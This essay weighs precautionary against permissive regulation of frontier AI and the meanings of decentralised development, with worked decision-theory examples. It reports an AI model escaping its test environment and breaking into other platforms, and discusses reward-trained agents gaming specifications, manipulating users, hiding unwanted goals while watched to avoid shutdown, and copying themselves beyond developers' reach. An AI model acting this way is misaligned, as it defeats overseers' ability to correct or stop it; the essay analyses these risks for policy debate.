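# Precautionary and permissive regulation of AI, and whether its development should be decentralised

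## The dispute and its terms

Governments must choose between precautionary and permissive regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), as they had to with drugs, aircraft and nuclear power. Under precautionary regulation, a developer must show that a system is acceptably safe before building or releasing it. Under permissive regulation, anyone may build and release a system until somebody shows that it does harm. A related question is whether a few organisations or many should develop the most capable systems. Some of the researchers who did most to create modern AI disagree sharply about regulation, while their disagreement about who should develop it is less clear-cut.

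Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. In September 2025, at a gathering of prizewinners in Heidelberg, a journalist asked him about a proposal from advisers to the United Nations for a framework on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Sutton strongly opposed it. "I think it is far too early for regulation about AI," he said, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025), and he asked for "permissionless innovation", the term that advocates of permissive regulation prefer. He worries most about central control, in which one authority or a few companies decide what AI others may build or release. Three months earlier, he had told an audience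 in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, both want binding limits. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, Bengio said that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it. He would have governments license frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time, much as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and would make liability insurance compulsory. Hinton wants somebody to check models before release. *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* (Loupia, 2026) reported that he fears an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027, a giant failure of the power supply or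 the banks. In TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, he warned that proper regulation may come only after a serious incident. Calls for rules multiplied in the autumn of 2026, though Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, saw little interest from the White House.

Safety advocates are people who want binding limits on the most capable AI because they fear catastrophe. They include researchers, company staff and campaigners. Their opponents include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team.

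### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof, meaning the duty to produce the evidence, falls on the developer under precaution and on the regulator under permission. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours the permissive default, describes the choice as "guilty until proven innocent" or "innocent until proven guilty". The comparison is biased towards the permissive side, because courts presume innocence in order to protect people, and few would presume that an untested drug is safe.

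Suppose a small company builds an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, to manage its customers' bank accounts. The agent pays bills, moves savings and cancels subscriptions. Under precautionary rules, the company must gather evidence on how often the agent paid the wrong party in trials, whether a fraudster's e-mail could trick it into making a transfer, and whether it stopped when the customer told it to. The company can't sell the agent until an outside body decides that the results are good enough. Under permissive rules, the company can start selling the agent whenever it likes. If money goes missing, customers can sue and a consumer agency investigates, but the agency must show that the agent caused the losses before it can order a recall.

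The default matters most when the evidence is thin. If nobody can tell whether the agent is safe, precaution keeps it off the market and permission leaves it on. Permission therefore lets through some products that turn out to be dangerous, and precaution holds back some that would have done good. The main complaint of *Counterpoint*, an opinion piece in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is that the people a withheld product would have helped are hard to see. An early example is misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers, whose slow approval by the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s led to up to 15,000 deaths, according to the article. Its main example is driverless cars, for which a model from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University links a 5% regulatory delay to 15,500 additional road deaths. Such figures depend on guesses about how many patients would have taken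 the drug, or how much more safely the cars would drive than people do, but holding back a beneficial product is still a real error.

Both defaults are less extreme than their critics claim. Permissive regulation leaves courts, contracts, product liability and consumer protection in place, and *Counterpoint* points out that American agencies already apply their existing powers to AI in medicine, securities trading and road vehicles. Bengio's proposal, like drug regulation, does not require a developer to rule out every conceivable harm. Drug regulators ask whether the evidence of safety is good enough, given what the drug is for, and "acceptably safe" has the same sense here.

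A precautionary rule must also specify when it applies. Bengio names two points, before training and before deployment, while Hinton's check comes before release. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objects to any rule that tries to make models themselves safe and prefers rules on how people use them. It argues that control over development could create an imbalance of power too severe to undo. Safety advocates also argue from irreversible harm, but here the harm would come from regulation. In the case of the banking agent, a rule on use would bind whoever used it on real accounts but leave the company free to train whatever it wanted.

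Some binding rules do not move the burden of proof. In October 2026 more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, asked for an international body to standardise the containment of AI systems during testing and keep a record of failures (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). That summer an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other platforms. The signatories want developers to report every such failure to the new body, which would eventually publish the reports. A developer could comply and still release a model without permission. Supporters of permissive regulation might even welcome the reports, because a regulator that has to prove harm needs to know about it.

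### Where the two defaults came from

The precautionary principle entered international politics through environmental policy. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is a fairly weak commitment, because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but does not make the polluter prove anything. A stronger version came from an academic meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998. The Wingspread Statement called for precautionary measures even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and it put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. People who argue about precaution in AI usually mean the Wingspread version.

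Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, did most to turn permissionless innovation into a general doctrine, above all in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (second edition, 2016). People who worked on the early internet already used the phrase for the freedom to launch a new service without asking anybody. Thierer concluded from the internet's success that governments should permit experiments with new technologies by default. He applied this conclusion to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft chapter published on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front. Engineers learn from failures, he argued, so a rule that forbids experiments also prevents them from learning, and precaution can miss unforeseen harms while blocking harmless products. He treats permissionless innovation as another name for the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which calls for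 protecting the freedom to innovate while planning for side effects.

Thierer would reserve the strictest precaution for harms that are very likely, concrete, imminent, "irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". In 2022 he thought that autonomous weapons met this test, as perhaps did some police uses of profiling software, but that the vast majority of AI did not. If the "or" means that irreversibility alone is enough, a regulator could stop a system whose danger is permanent but uncertain, and Bengio could accept the rule as it stands. But Thierer also expects critics to prove the danger by weighing costs against benefits. The dispute is therefore partly about whether frontier AI belongs with weapons or with ordinary software, and partly about who must prove it.

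In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that governments get more than one attempt at regulation, and should make rules and revise them as evidence comes in. Early rules can easily address the wrong danger. They recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried about passengers suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They also consider waiting a decision, since a technology goes on changing society in the meantime. They concede that revising rules is hard in practice, because legislatures seldom reopen a compromise they fought to reach.

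### Weights, open and closed models, and compute

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with arbitrary values. The model makes a prediction, then a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The final weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

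The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) sorts models by which of their three components outsiders can get: the training data, the weights, and the code for preparing the data and training the model.

- A closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, gives outsiders none of them. They send requests to the developer's service and receive answers.
- An open-weight model comes with its weights, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and adjust with their own data.
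- An open-source model comes with its weights and its code, plus the training data or a detailed account of it. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, is one, and because researchers had the data and saved copies from different stages of training, they could insert new facts and watch the model memorise or forget them.

Permissive regulation depends on putting things right afterwards, which is harder with open weights than with closed ones. If the banking agent is closed and begins to misdirect payments, the company can correct it or switch it off for everyone the same day. If the company has published the weights, a regulator can order it to stop distributing them, but existing copies will keep working on other people's machines, and their owners can remove the company's safeguards. Customers who do not want a supplier to be able to withdraw or change a product at will would see this loss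 of control as a benefit.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into producing the weights. For language models engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads in training. Of the six operations, about two go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. A regulator can make this estimate before the training run begins, when there is no model to test, and compute is therefore a convenient trigger for precautionary rules. It is a rough one, since better methods get more capability out of the same arithmetic. At a conference in Edmonton in 2025, Sutton counted limits on computing power among the calls for central control, along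 with letters asking for a pause and efforts to align AI with people's goals, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

### Three meanings of decentralised development

Everybody in this dispute can claim to be in favour of decentralisation, because the word covers at least three arrangements. They spread different things.

One form of decentralisation is a market with many independent developers. For example, forty companies might each train and sell their own banking agent. No company could dictate terms to customers, but each could keep its weights private and withdraw a faulty product.

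Open weights are another. A single company might train the agent and publish the weights, and thousands of users would then run and modify it as they pleased. The company would still choose what to train and hold the money to train it, and it may decide not to publish the next version.

In pooled training, several parties share the work of making one model. Forty credit unions might build a banking agent together without showing each other their customers' records. Each would use its own computers and records to calculate adjustments to the model's weights and send only the adjustments, which the group would merge before the next round. The data and machines would stay in forty places, but the result would be one model, which the members could well keep closed.

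A person can consistently want one of these and oppose another. An economist who worries about monopoly may want many developers and have no view on weights. A safety advocate may accept a dozen licensed companies with closed models but oppose open weights, because nobody can recall them. Someone who fears a race between developers may instead prefer a single careful developer that publishes the weights of its older models. A supporter of compute limits has particular reason to dislike pooled training, which could divide a very large run among sites that each look too small to notice.

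Sutton's ideal does not exactly match any of the three. He wants "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to mutual benefit. In February 2026, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) still contrasted this with control based on "fear/safety". In Heidelberg he compared a good society to a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none dominates. Of the three, this is closest to the market with many developers. NUS News reported that the Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded, will give away all its research, but free research is not the same as free model weights. Bengio told the Security Council that the concentration of power was one of three global threats from AI, and complained that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions. Both men object to rule by the few, but Bengio wants to bring the few under public authority,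 while Sutton expects that authority to become the problem.

### Two questions, and the claims that connect them

Who bears the burden of proof is a separate question from how widely development is spread. A state could require every frontier model to pass demanding tests and then pay developers to publish the weights of those that pass. The European Union's AI Act goes some way in this direction. It places duties on the makers of general-purpose models and exempts open-source releases from some of these duties. Conversely, an unregulated market can end in monopoly. Standard Oil controlled about nine-tenths of American oil refining by 1880, ten years before Congress passed the first federal antitrust law. AI has some of the features that favour monopoly, since training a frontier model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. Even without any safety rules, one company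 could come to decide what AI everyone else could use.

The claim that regulation leads to control by a few is therefore a causal one, which evidence can support or weaken. Opponents of precaution make several such claims. They say that regulation slows useful AI, which implies that similar products should arrive later, or not at all, where rules are stricter. They also say that safety rules strengthen the largest companies, either because small firms cannot afford to comply or through regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate. Finally, they say that distributing AI widely prevents abuse of power and gives defenders the same tools as attackers.

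Safety advocates claim that advanced AI could do irreversible harm through deliberate misuse or through misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. If they are right, a regulator who waits for proof of harm may get it too late to act. They add that open weights put dangerous abilities within reach of people who would otherwise lack them. The measure for this is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A dangerous model can have a marginal risk close to zero if an equally capable one is already in circulation. Finally, they claim that developers will take less care as more of them compete, and that each additional developer is another chance for a serious mistake, which contradicts Sutton's picture of the reef.

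## The case against control driven by fear, and the replies

Sutton has made his case mostly in talks. In Edmonton in May 2025 he compared controlling AI with controlling people, and in Heidelberg that September he described the kind of society he would prefer. The abstract of Sutton's February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, joins the two thoughts in one sentence. Together the remarks make an argument with four premises:

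1. Calls to pause AI, to align it with people's goals or to limit its computing power resemble calls to control people.
2. Fear drives both.
3. Whenever one party gains dominant control, dystopia follows.
4. People and machines flourish when agents with different goals cooperate and none of them dominates, as in a coral reef or a jungle.

Sutton concludes that people should resist central control of AI and seek decentralised cooperation. He gave limits on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions as examples of controlling people, according to BetaKit, and called the arguments for controlling people and AI "eerily similar".

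The conclusion also assumes that safety rules amount to dominant control, and many do not. An aviation authority can ground an airliner, but it does not run the airlines, and other countries have their own authorities. Sutton worries about who would hold the power. He told BTA that it would be some government, and "maybe it would be Donald Trump". According to NUS News, he said in Singapore that central authorities might abuse their power and become authoritarian, or slow down everyday life with friction. A government could indeed use licences for frontier models to reward its friends and punish its critics. The danger is greatest with a single world authority that can veto any project, and much smaller where several states each enforce published tests and developers can appeal to a court.

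Bengio said in September 2026 that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Arms control has never depended on one dominant authority. The United States and the Soviet Union, rivals of similar strength, agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, which is close to the arrangement Sutton fears.

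### Whether fear discredits a rule

Fear explains why people ask for a rule, but it does not show whether the danger is real. A tenant who fears a fire may ask the landlord to check the wiring, but that fear has no bearing on whether the wiring is faulty. Sutton's warning about dystopia is also a fear, and that is no reason to dismiss it.

In Shanghai in September 2025, Sutton also called the fear of AI exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng regards the warnings as a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation, and that he told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. Some companies could gain from rules that their competitors cannot afford to follow. But the critics have interests too.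 Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in 2026 to start his own AI laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*), which could lose from strict rules on new AI. Few people on either side lack a financial interest, so having one is not enough to refute a speaker.

Hinton considers the risk of losing control of AI significant and says that experts are guessing at the odds, according to *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026). TechRadar reported that he has also suggested people might have been better off never developing AI. Such guesses could be too high or too low, so Hinton's admission that the odds are uncertain does not support Sutton's view that the concerns are overblown.

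Sutton argues more directly that the AI systems people fear do not exist yet. He suggested in a talk that worrying about them may reveal more about how people treat strangers than about the machines. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, answers that Sutton predicts what future AI will be able to do by reasoning about its algorithms, and that the same method can be used to ask what such a system would want. Byrnes works full-time on that question and is pessimistic about the answer.

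### Controlling a product and controlling a person

Controlling a person needs a justification because the person loses something by it. When a regulator recalls a faulty AI banking agent, the company loses money, but the agent, as far as anyone knows, loses nothing. The comparison with censorship therefore works only for AI systems that have interests of their own. Sutton expects that some will have them. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* recounts that Sutton argued at a University of Toronto conference in 2023 that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people might come to see some of them as citizens instead of tools. Emmett Shear, of the AI company Softmax, makes a similar point in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* He defines a slave as a being whom others steer and who cannot steer them back, and says that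 a machine in the same position is a tool.

But in Toronto Sutton made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, and in Heidelberg he said that most current AI is computation, not true intelligence. By his own account, then, regulators are dealing with products today. His comparison would apply only to later systems, and someone would need a way to tell when a system had become more than a product. He has said that he does not know how anyone could regulate a genuinely intelligent being.

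One reply is that states already regulate intelligent beings. Surgeons and pilots, for example, must prove their competence before they start work. If AI systems had interests of their own, they would have a claim to fair treatment, but not an exemption from the law.

Alignment also differs from censorship because a censor frustrates wishes that a person already has, while an untrained system has none. Its developers must choose a reward or a set of examples to train it, and their choice will shape its goals whether or not they call this alignment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, compared the task to raising children. He said parents should not plan a daughter's career, but can reasonably try to bring her up to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everybody could agree on. He then accepted that parents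 teach general principles, and added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This condition is also a problem for permissive regulation, because most of the people who would have to live alongside superhuman AI have no say in whether a company builds it.

### Cooperation and equality of power

Sutton admits that humans often "suck" at cooperation, as he put it in Edmonton. Part of the explanation is a well-known problem in game theory, which Barfuss (2025) sets out in lecture slides. Each of N people can pay a cost c to produce something that gives everybody, including the payer, a benefit b, where

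b < c < N × b.

Suppose ten households can each pay c = 5 towards a flood wall, and every payment is worth b = 1 to each household. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and comes out 5 ahead. But whatever the others do, a household that refuses is better off by c − b = 4, because it saves 5 and loses only the 1 its own payment would have brought it. So all ten refuse, and the wall is never built.

The traditional remedies for the overuse of shared resources are an outside authority or private ownership. Barfuss points out that neither is available for resources that the whole planet shares. He also gives Sutton some support, because communities have managed local resources well without a central authority, and central authorities tend to overuse resources too. But these decentralised arrangements are hard to scale up, and AI is a worldwide technology.

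People who cooperate usually rely on more than good will. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that societies are organised around shared judgements about acceptable behaviour, and that developers should design AI to recognise these norms and adapt as they change. Her proposal does not depend on a single ruler, but it does put a constraint on AI that Sutton's discussion of different goals leaves out.

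Reefs and jungles are poor evidence that free competition prevents domination. The ecologist Joseph Connell proposed in 1978 that both stay diverse because storms and other disturbances keep interrupting competition before the strongest species can crowd out the rest. Reef animals also eat one another, so a reef can flourish for thousands of years while most of its fish fare badly.

Another of Sutton's views is hard to reconcile with a world in which nothing dominates. He told Patel that no government or consensus runs the world, that researchers will find out how intelligence works and go on to build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power. He concludes that AI or technologically augmented humans will succeed humanity as it is now. Power would then be shared unequally between ordinary people and their successors, even if the successors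 shared it evenly among themselves.

Sutton expects the successors to be numerous. In a 2026 interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, with whom he founded Oak Lab, argue that the world is far too complex for one system to learn everything. Javed adds that the two largest systems in the world could not fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. This is a good reason to doubt that a single AI will know everything, but a party can dominate others without knowing everything, as empires have. Sutton denies that humans would become irrelevant and expects the world to become more interesting for them, but he does not explain what would protect them.

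A small calculation shows why equality matters. Let G be what a stronger party expects to gain by continuing to cooperate with a weaker one, and S what it would gain by taking the weaker party's possessions. An attempt to take them succeeds with probability p, and failure costs the attacker L. If the stronger party cares only about its own gain, it will cooperate as long as

G > p × S − (1 − p) × L.

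Between equals, p is about one half. If a failed attack loses as much as a successful one gains, the right-hand side is zero, and even a modest gain from trade keeps the peace. As one side becomes much more capable, p approaches 1, the loss from failure stops mattering, and the condition becomes G > S, so trade must be worth more to the stronger party than everything it could take. Byrnes gives the example of Europeans, who could have profited from trading with Native Americans but profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had.

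At the Toronto conference, the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and according to Rifat's account, Sutton agreed. But humans have exterminated less smart animals. European sailors first encountered Steller's sea cow, a large relative of the manatee, in 1741. Hunters killed it for its meat, without any ill will, and had wiped it out by about 1768.

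The calculation leaves out affection. Byrnes observes that working adults could rob their retired parents but do not want to. People might live safely beside far more capable AI if it cared about them in the same way. Conitzer asks how alignment would work if AI were as far beyond humans in ability as humans are beyond ants, and suggests that many current proposals may fall far short then. This is as much a problem for safety advocates who count on alignment as for Sutton.

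### Agents that learn from reward

Whether AI would care about people depends on how developers train it. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, predict agents that learn mainly by acting in the world instead of from human text. A part of the program called the reward function turns the results of each action into a number, and the agent learns to make that number larger. Silver and Sutton would compute it from things that can be measured. For a user who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

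r = a₁ × (heart-rate score) + a₂ × (hours slept) + a₃ × (steps taken).

A second learning process would adjust the coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ according to how satisfied the user was. The proposal uses a neural network instead of this sum, but the idea is the same.

Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to make such an agent safe. He argues that a very capable fitness agent would force the user to exercise without end, because that would get the highest score. Engineers already see harmless versions of this, known as specification gaming. One program learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles instead of finishing the course. Adjusting the coefficients does not help if every available setting leads to dangerous behaviour. User feedback does not help either, because a capable agent could get better feedback by pressuring or manipulating the user.

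Even a reward function without loopholes might produce the wrong goals. Before carrying out a plan, an agent judges it using a learned estimate of the result's value. That estimate may be wrong in situations the agent did not meet in training, and training corrects it only after the agent has acted. If the agent has by then copied itself out of its developer's reach, the correction comes too late.

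Engineers now correct faults by watching the agent, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to keep working and stay profitable until agents can plan well enough to foresee the correction. An agent with unwanted goals would then behave well while people were watching, since bad behaviour would lead them to change it or switch it off. He is less worried about language models that learned mostly by imitating human text, because they pick up human habits. But he saw more deceit in models as developers added reinforcement learning.

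Silver gave a partial answer in a podcast, where he discussed the imaginary machine that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked for as many as possible. He said a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course, but added that much research remained to be done. Byrnes thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still specify in code what counts as distress or well-being.

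Sutton's answer concerns the agent's surroundings more than its reward. In Singapore, according to NUS News, he urged people to change the surroundings that AI systems grow up in rather than the systems themselves. He believes AI that grows up where cooperation is rational will cooperate, just as people do. Byrnes's post contains an objection to this too. If cooperation benefits an agent in 95% of situations, an agent that cares only about its own reward learns a reason to cooperate only in those situations. Most people keep to norms in the other 5% because they care about others or want to fit in, but the agent would lack these motives unless its developers knew how to supply them.

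Byrnes's argument is theoretical, and the evidence doesn't justify his near certainty that such an agent would only be pretending to be kind. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to get rid of agents that cheat, and some of what they learn from doing so may apply to more capable agents. The main disagreement is about whether dangerous goals will become apparent while people can still correct them. Byrnes thinks a safe design probably exists, since some very intelligent people are also kind, and he wants Silver and Sutton to look for it.

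His reply does not by itself support central control. In a comment below the post, he says he expects this kind of AI to need so little computing power that trying to stop its spread would be rather hopeless. Sutton and Javed of Oak Lab want to run a system with a trillion weights on 20 watts, about the power of a small light bulb, and Javed thinks this could be possible in five to ten years. If they succeed, limits on computing power would do little to restrain the systems that worry Byrnes most.

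### Regulating applications instead of the technology

Ng distrusts safety rules much as Sutton does, but he holds a nearly opposite view of AI. Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity and welcomes this, while Ng considers AI a useful tool and calls talk of extinction science fiction. *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023) distinguishes the technology, such as a general model, from its applications, such as a chat service or a medical device built on that model. Ng wants good rules for applications and says that LeCun, who also argues for open platforms, makes the same distinction. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar position at King Charles's AI meeting in September 2026, where he told lawmakers to regulate products.

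The same model could run the banking agent, where a mistake could empty somebody's account, and a chess tutor, where a mistake would only lose a game. An inspector who examined only the model could not know which risks mattered, so it makes sense to test the agent where it handles money. Ng praised the European Union's AI Act for assessing applications that sort job candidates or predict crime, but objected to its reporting duties for developers of general models, including those that intend to release them openly. He argued that such duties would slow down a technology whose benefits, like those of electricity, far exceed its harms, and would make it harder for other countries to catch up with the United States.

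Ng's distinction is about where the law should apply, and it leaves open who should bear the burden of proof. Regulators already require makers of many medical devices to show that the devices are safe before selling them. Someone could accept the distinction and still want precautionary rules for every dangerous application.

The main objection is that some dangers arise before anybody has chosen an application. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was still in a test environment. A thief who copies a model's weights will not seek approval before using them. If Byrnes is right about agents that hide their goals, the danger begins in training. Bengio proposes one check before training and another before deployment to address cases like these, which a law on applications would reach late or not at all.

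Ng could reply that testing a model, or using it inside the company, is also an application. But a law that covered those uses would supervise the developer's own laboratory, leaving little distinction between regulating applications and regulating the technology. The comparison with electricity does little to support him, because governments set safety standards for kettles but also license nuclear power stations, since a reactor can do great harm before anyone uses its electricity.

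Rules on applications alone could also leave the wrong companies responsible for finding and fixing a model's flaws. If forty small companies build on one model with a hidden weakness, each of them must look for it, and none may be able to repair it. The developer could test once and fix the model for everybody. Ng's worry about burdens on developers applies most to small teams that publish their models, and least to a large company that sells one model to thousands of businesses.

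## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of harm

A regulator who doesn't know whether a new technology is safe can make two mistakes: blocking a safe technology (a false alarm) or allowing a harmful one (a miss). Stricter rules reduce misses but increase false alarms, and reducing both requires better evidence.

Let p be the probability that the technology is harmful, B the benefit if it is safe, and H the loss if it is harmful. On average, releasing it is worth

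(1 − p) × B − p × H.

A permanent ban is worth zero, so release is the better choice whenever

p < B / (B + H).

If the possible loss is ten times the possible benefit, releasing an AI system has a positive expected value only when the probability of harm, p, is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, p must be below about 0.1%. Estimates of p for advanced AI differ widely, but two people who agree on p can still disagree about release because they have different losses in mind.

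Few safety advocates want a permanent ban, however. The usual alternative to releasing a product now is to decide later.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI banking agent would save its customers $100 million if it works properly and cost them $1 billion if it has a hidden flaw. The chance of a flaw is 5%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $1 billion = $45 million, which is better than a permanent ban.

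Waiting for one period reduces the benefit by a tenth, to $90 million. If engineers can find out in that time whether the agent is flawed, the company will release a sound agent and scrap a flawed one. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × $90 million = $85.5 million, almost twice as much as immediate release.

But perhaps the company could notice the flaw in use and switch the agent off after customers had lost only $50 million. Releasing the agent now would then be worth 0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $50 million = $92.5 million. Waiting would be a mistake, because it would give up $9.5 million in expected benefits to avoid $2.5 million in expected losses.

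Waiting is also a mistake if nobody learns anything from it. The company would then release the agent one period later with the same doubts, for an expected value of 85.5 − 50 = 35.5.

| Situation | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent, study reveals the truth | 45 | 85.5 |
| Harm is permanent, waiting teaches nothing | 45 | 35.5 |
| Harm can be stopped early, study reveals the truth | 92.5 | 85.5 |
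| Harm can be stopped early, waiting teaches nothing | 92.5 | 83 |

Waiting wins only when the harm is permanent and people can learn about it without releasing the product. More generally, let L be the loss that occurs before anybody can stop the harm, and d the share of the benefit that the delay uses up. If study reveals the truth, waiting is better when

p × L > d × (1 − p) × B.

With these numbers, L must exceed $190 million. The study can be quite imperfect. If it detects only a fraction q of flawed agents but produces no false alarms, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50q, which is better than immediate release when q is above 0.19. However, each period of waiting costs $10 million of benefit, so even a perfect study isn't worth waiting for beyond five periods.

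Thierer argues for permission on the grounds that engineers learn from failures. This assumes that knowledge comes from use and that people can repair what goes wrong. Bengio's proposal assumes that experts can learn something important before training or release, and that some failures are permanent. Byrnes's agent, which behaves well while people are watching, is a problem for both positions because neither a laboratory test nor a cautious launch would expose it. Waiting would help only if researchers used the time to invent better ways of looking inside such systems.

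If a company can find out whether the agent is flawed only by putting it into use, it can try the agent on a tenth of its customers first. Over one period, a sound agent would earn about $1 million in this trial, and a flawed one would cost $100 million instead of $1 billion. The trial is worth 0.95 × 91 − 0.05 × 100, or about $81 million, nearly as much as a perfect study. This assumes that the harm grows with the number of users. If a single copy could do all the damage, for example by spreading to other computers, the trial would be worth only about $36 million, less than releasing the agent to everybody at once.

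### Irreversibility and the value of keeping a choice open

When the harm is permanent and study reveals the truth, waiting is worth $40.5 million more than immediate release, although the agent is the same in both cases. The difference comes from being able to refuse release later. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value", or "quasi-option value" when it depends on new information.

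In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should allow permanent development of wilderness if it will later learn more about the benefits of preservation, according to the summary in Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). Flooding a valley for a dam is permanent, but people who wait can still build the dam the next year. The dam is therefore worth building only if its expected profit exceeds the value of keeping the choice open.

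The argument applies to AI only if the restriction is easier to undo than the harm. Legislatures seldom revise their rules, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede, and a temporary rule that becomes permanent in practice removes the option it was meant to preserve. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment that is approved too late.

In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied a broader problem, in which present actions can permanently raise future risk. They showed that more scientific uncertainty can justify stricter measures at first, because the more scientists have left to learn, the more a society gains by keeping its options open until they learn it.

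For harmful substances that build up as people consume, this result is sure to hold if people's prudence, roughly how much an uncertain future makes them hold back now, is at least twice their risk aversion. In the utility function that economists use most often, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The condition then reduces to γ ≤ 1. Many economists believe that γ is higher, in which case the result is not guaranteed. Although irreversibility is a good reason for caution, a society that expects to learn the truth in time to adapt may reasonably take more risk now.

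### How much evidence is enough

Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, treats the regulator as somebody reading an imperfect test. The regulator should block a product only when the result is sufficiently more likely to come from a harmful product than from a safe one. If correct decisions cost nothing, Kaivanto's formula for the required ratio becomes

K = ((1 − p) × B) / (p × H).

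For the banking agent with permanent harm, K = 95/50 = 1.9. The regulator should block the agent if the test result is at least 1.9 times as likely for a flawed agent as for a sound one. This standard depends on the stakes, so it is neither "innocent until proven guilty" nor the opposite.

The best rule for blocking agents depends heavily on the quality of the test. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and flawed agents score on average two standard deviations higher than sound ones. The best rule then blocks about 75% of flawed agents and about 9% of sound ones. If the averages are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the test barely distinguishes the two groups, and the regulator should block fewer than one agent in a thousand of either kind. But if the possible loss is $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the regulator using this weak test should block more than 98% of both.

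When the evidence is weak, people who disagree only moderately about the stakes can favour opposite policies, with some releasing almost everything and others blocking almost everything. Kaivanto expects this kind of polarisation wherever the public stops trusting scientists to tell harmful products from safe ones. This plausibly explains the AI dispute, in which people read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions. Better tests would narrow the disagreement even if nobody changed their values.

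Kaivanto also uses the model to compare the precautionary principle with its rival, the "innovation principle", which European industry groups have promoted since 2013. The two are compatible in their weak forms. The weak precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration allows cost-effective measures before the science is certain, and under the weak innovation principle, governments should consider the innovation that would be lost because of a rule. Both require an estimate of false alarms and misses.

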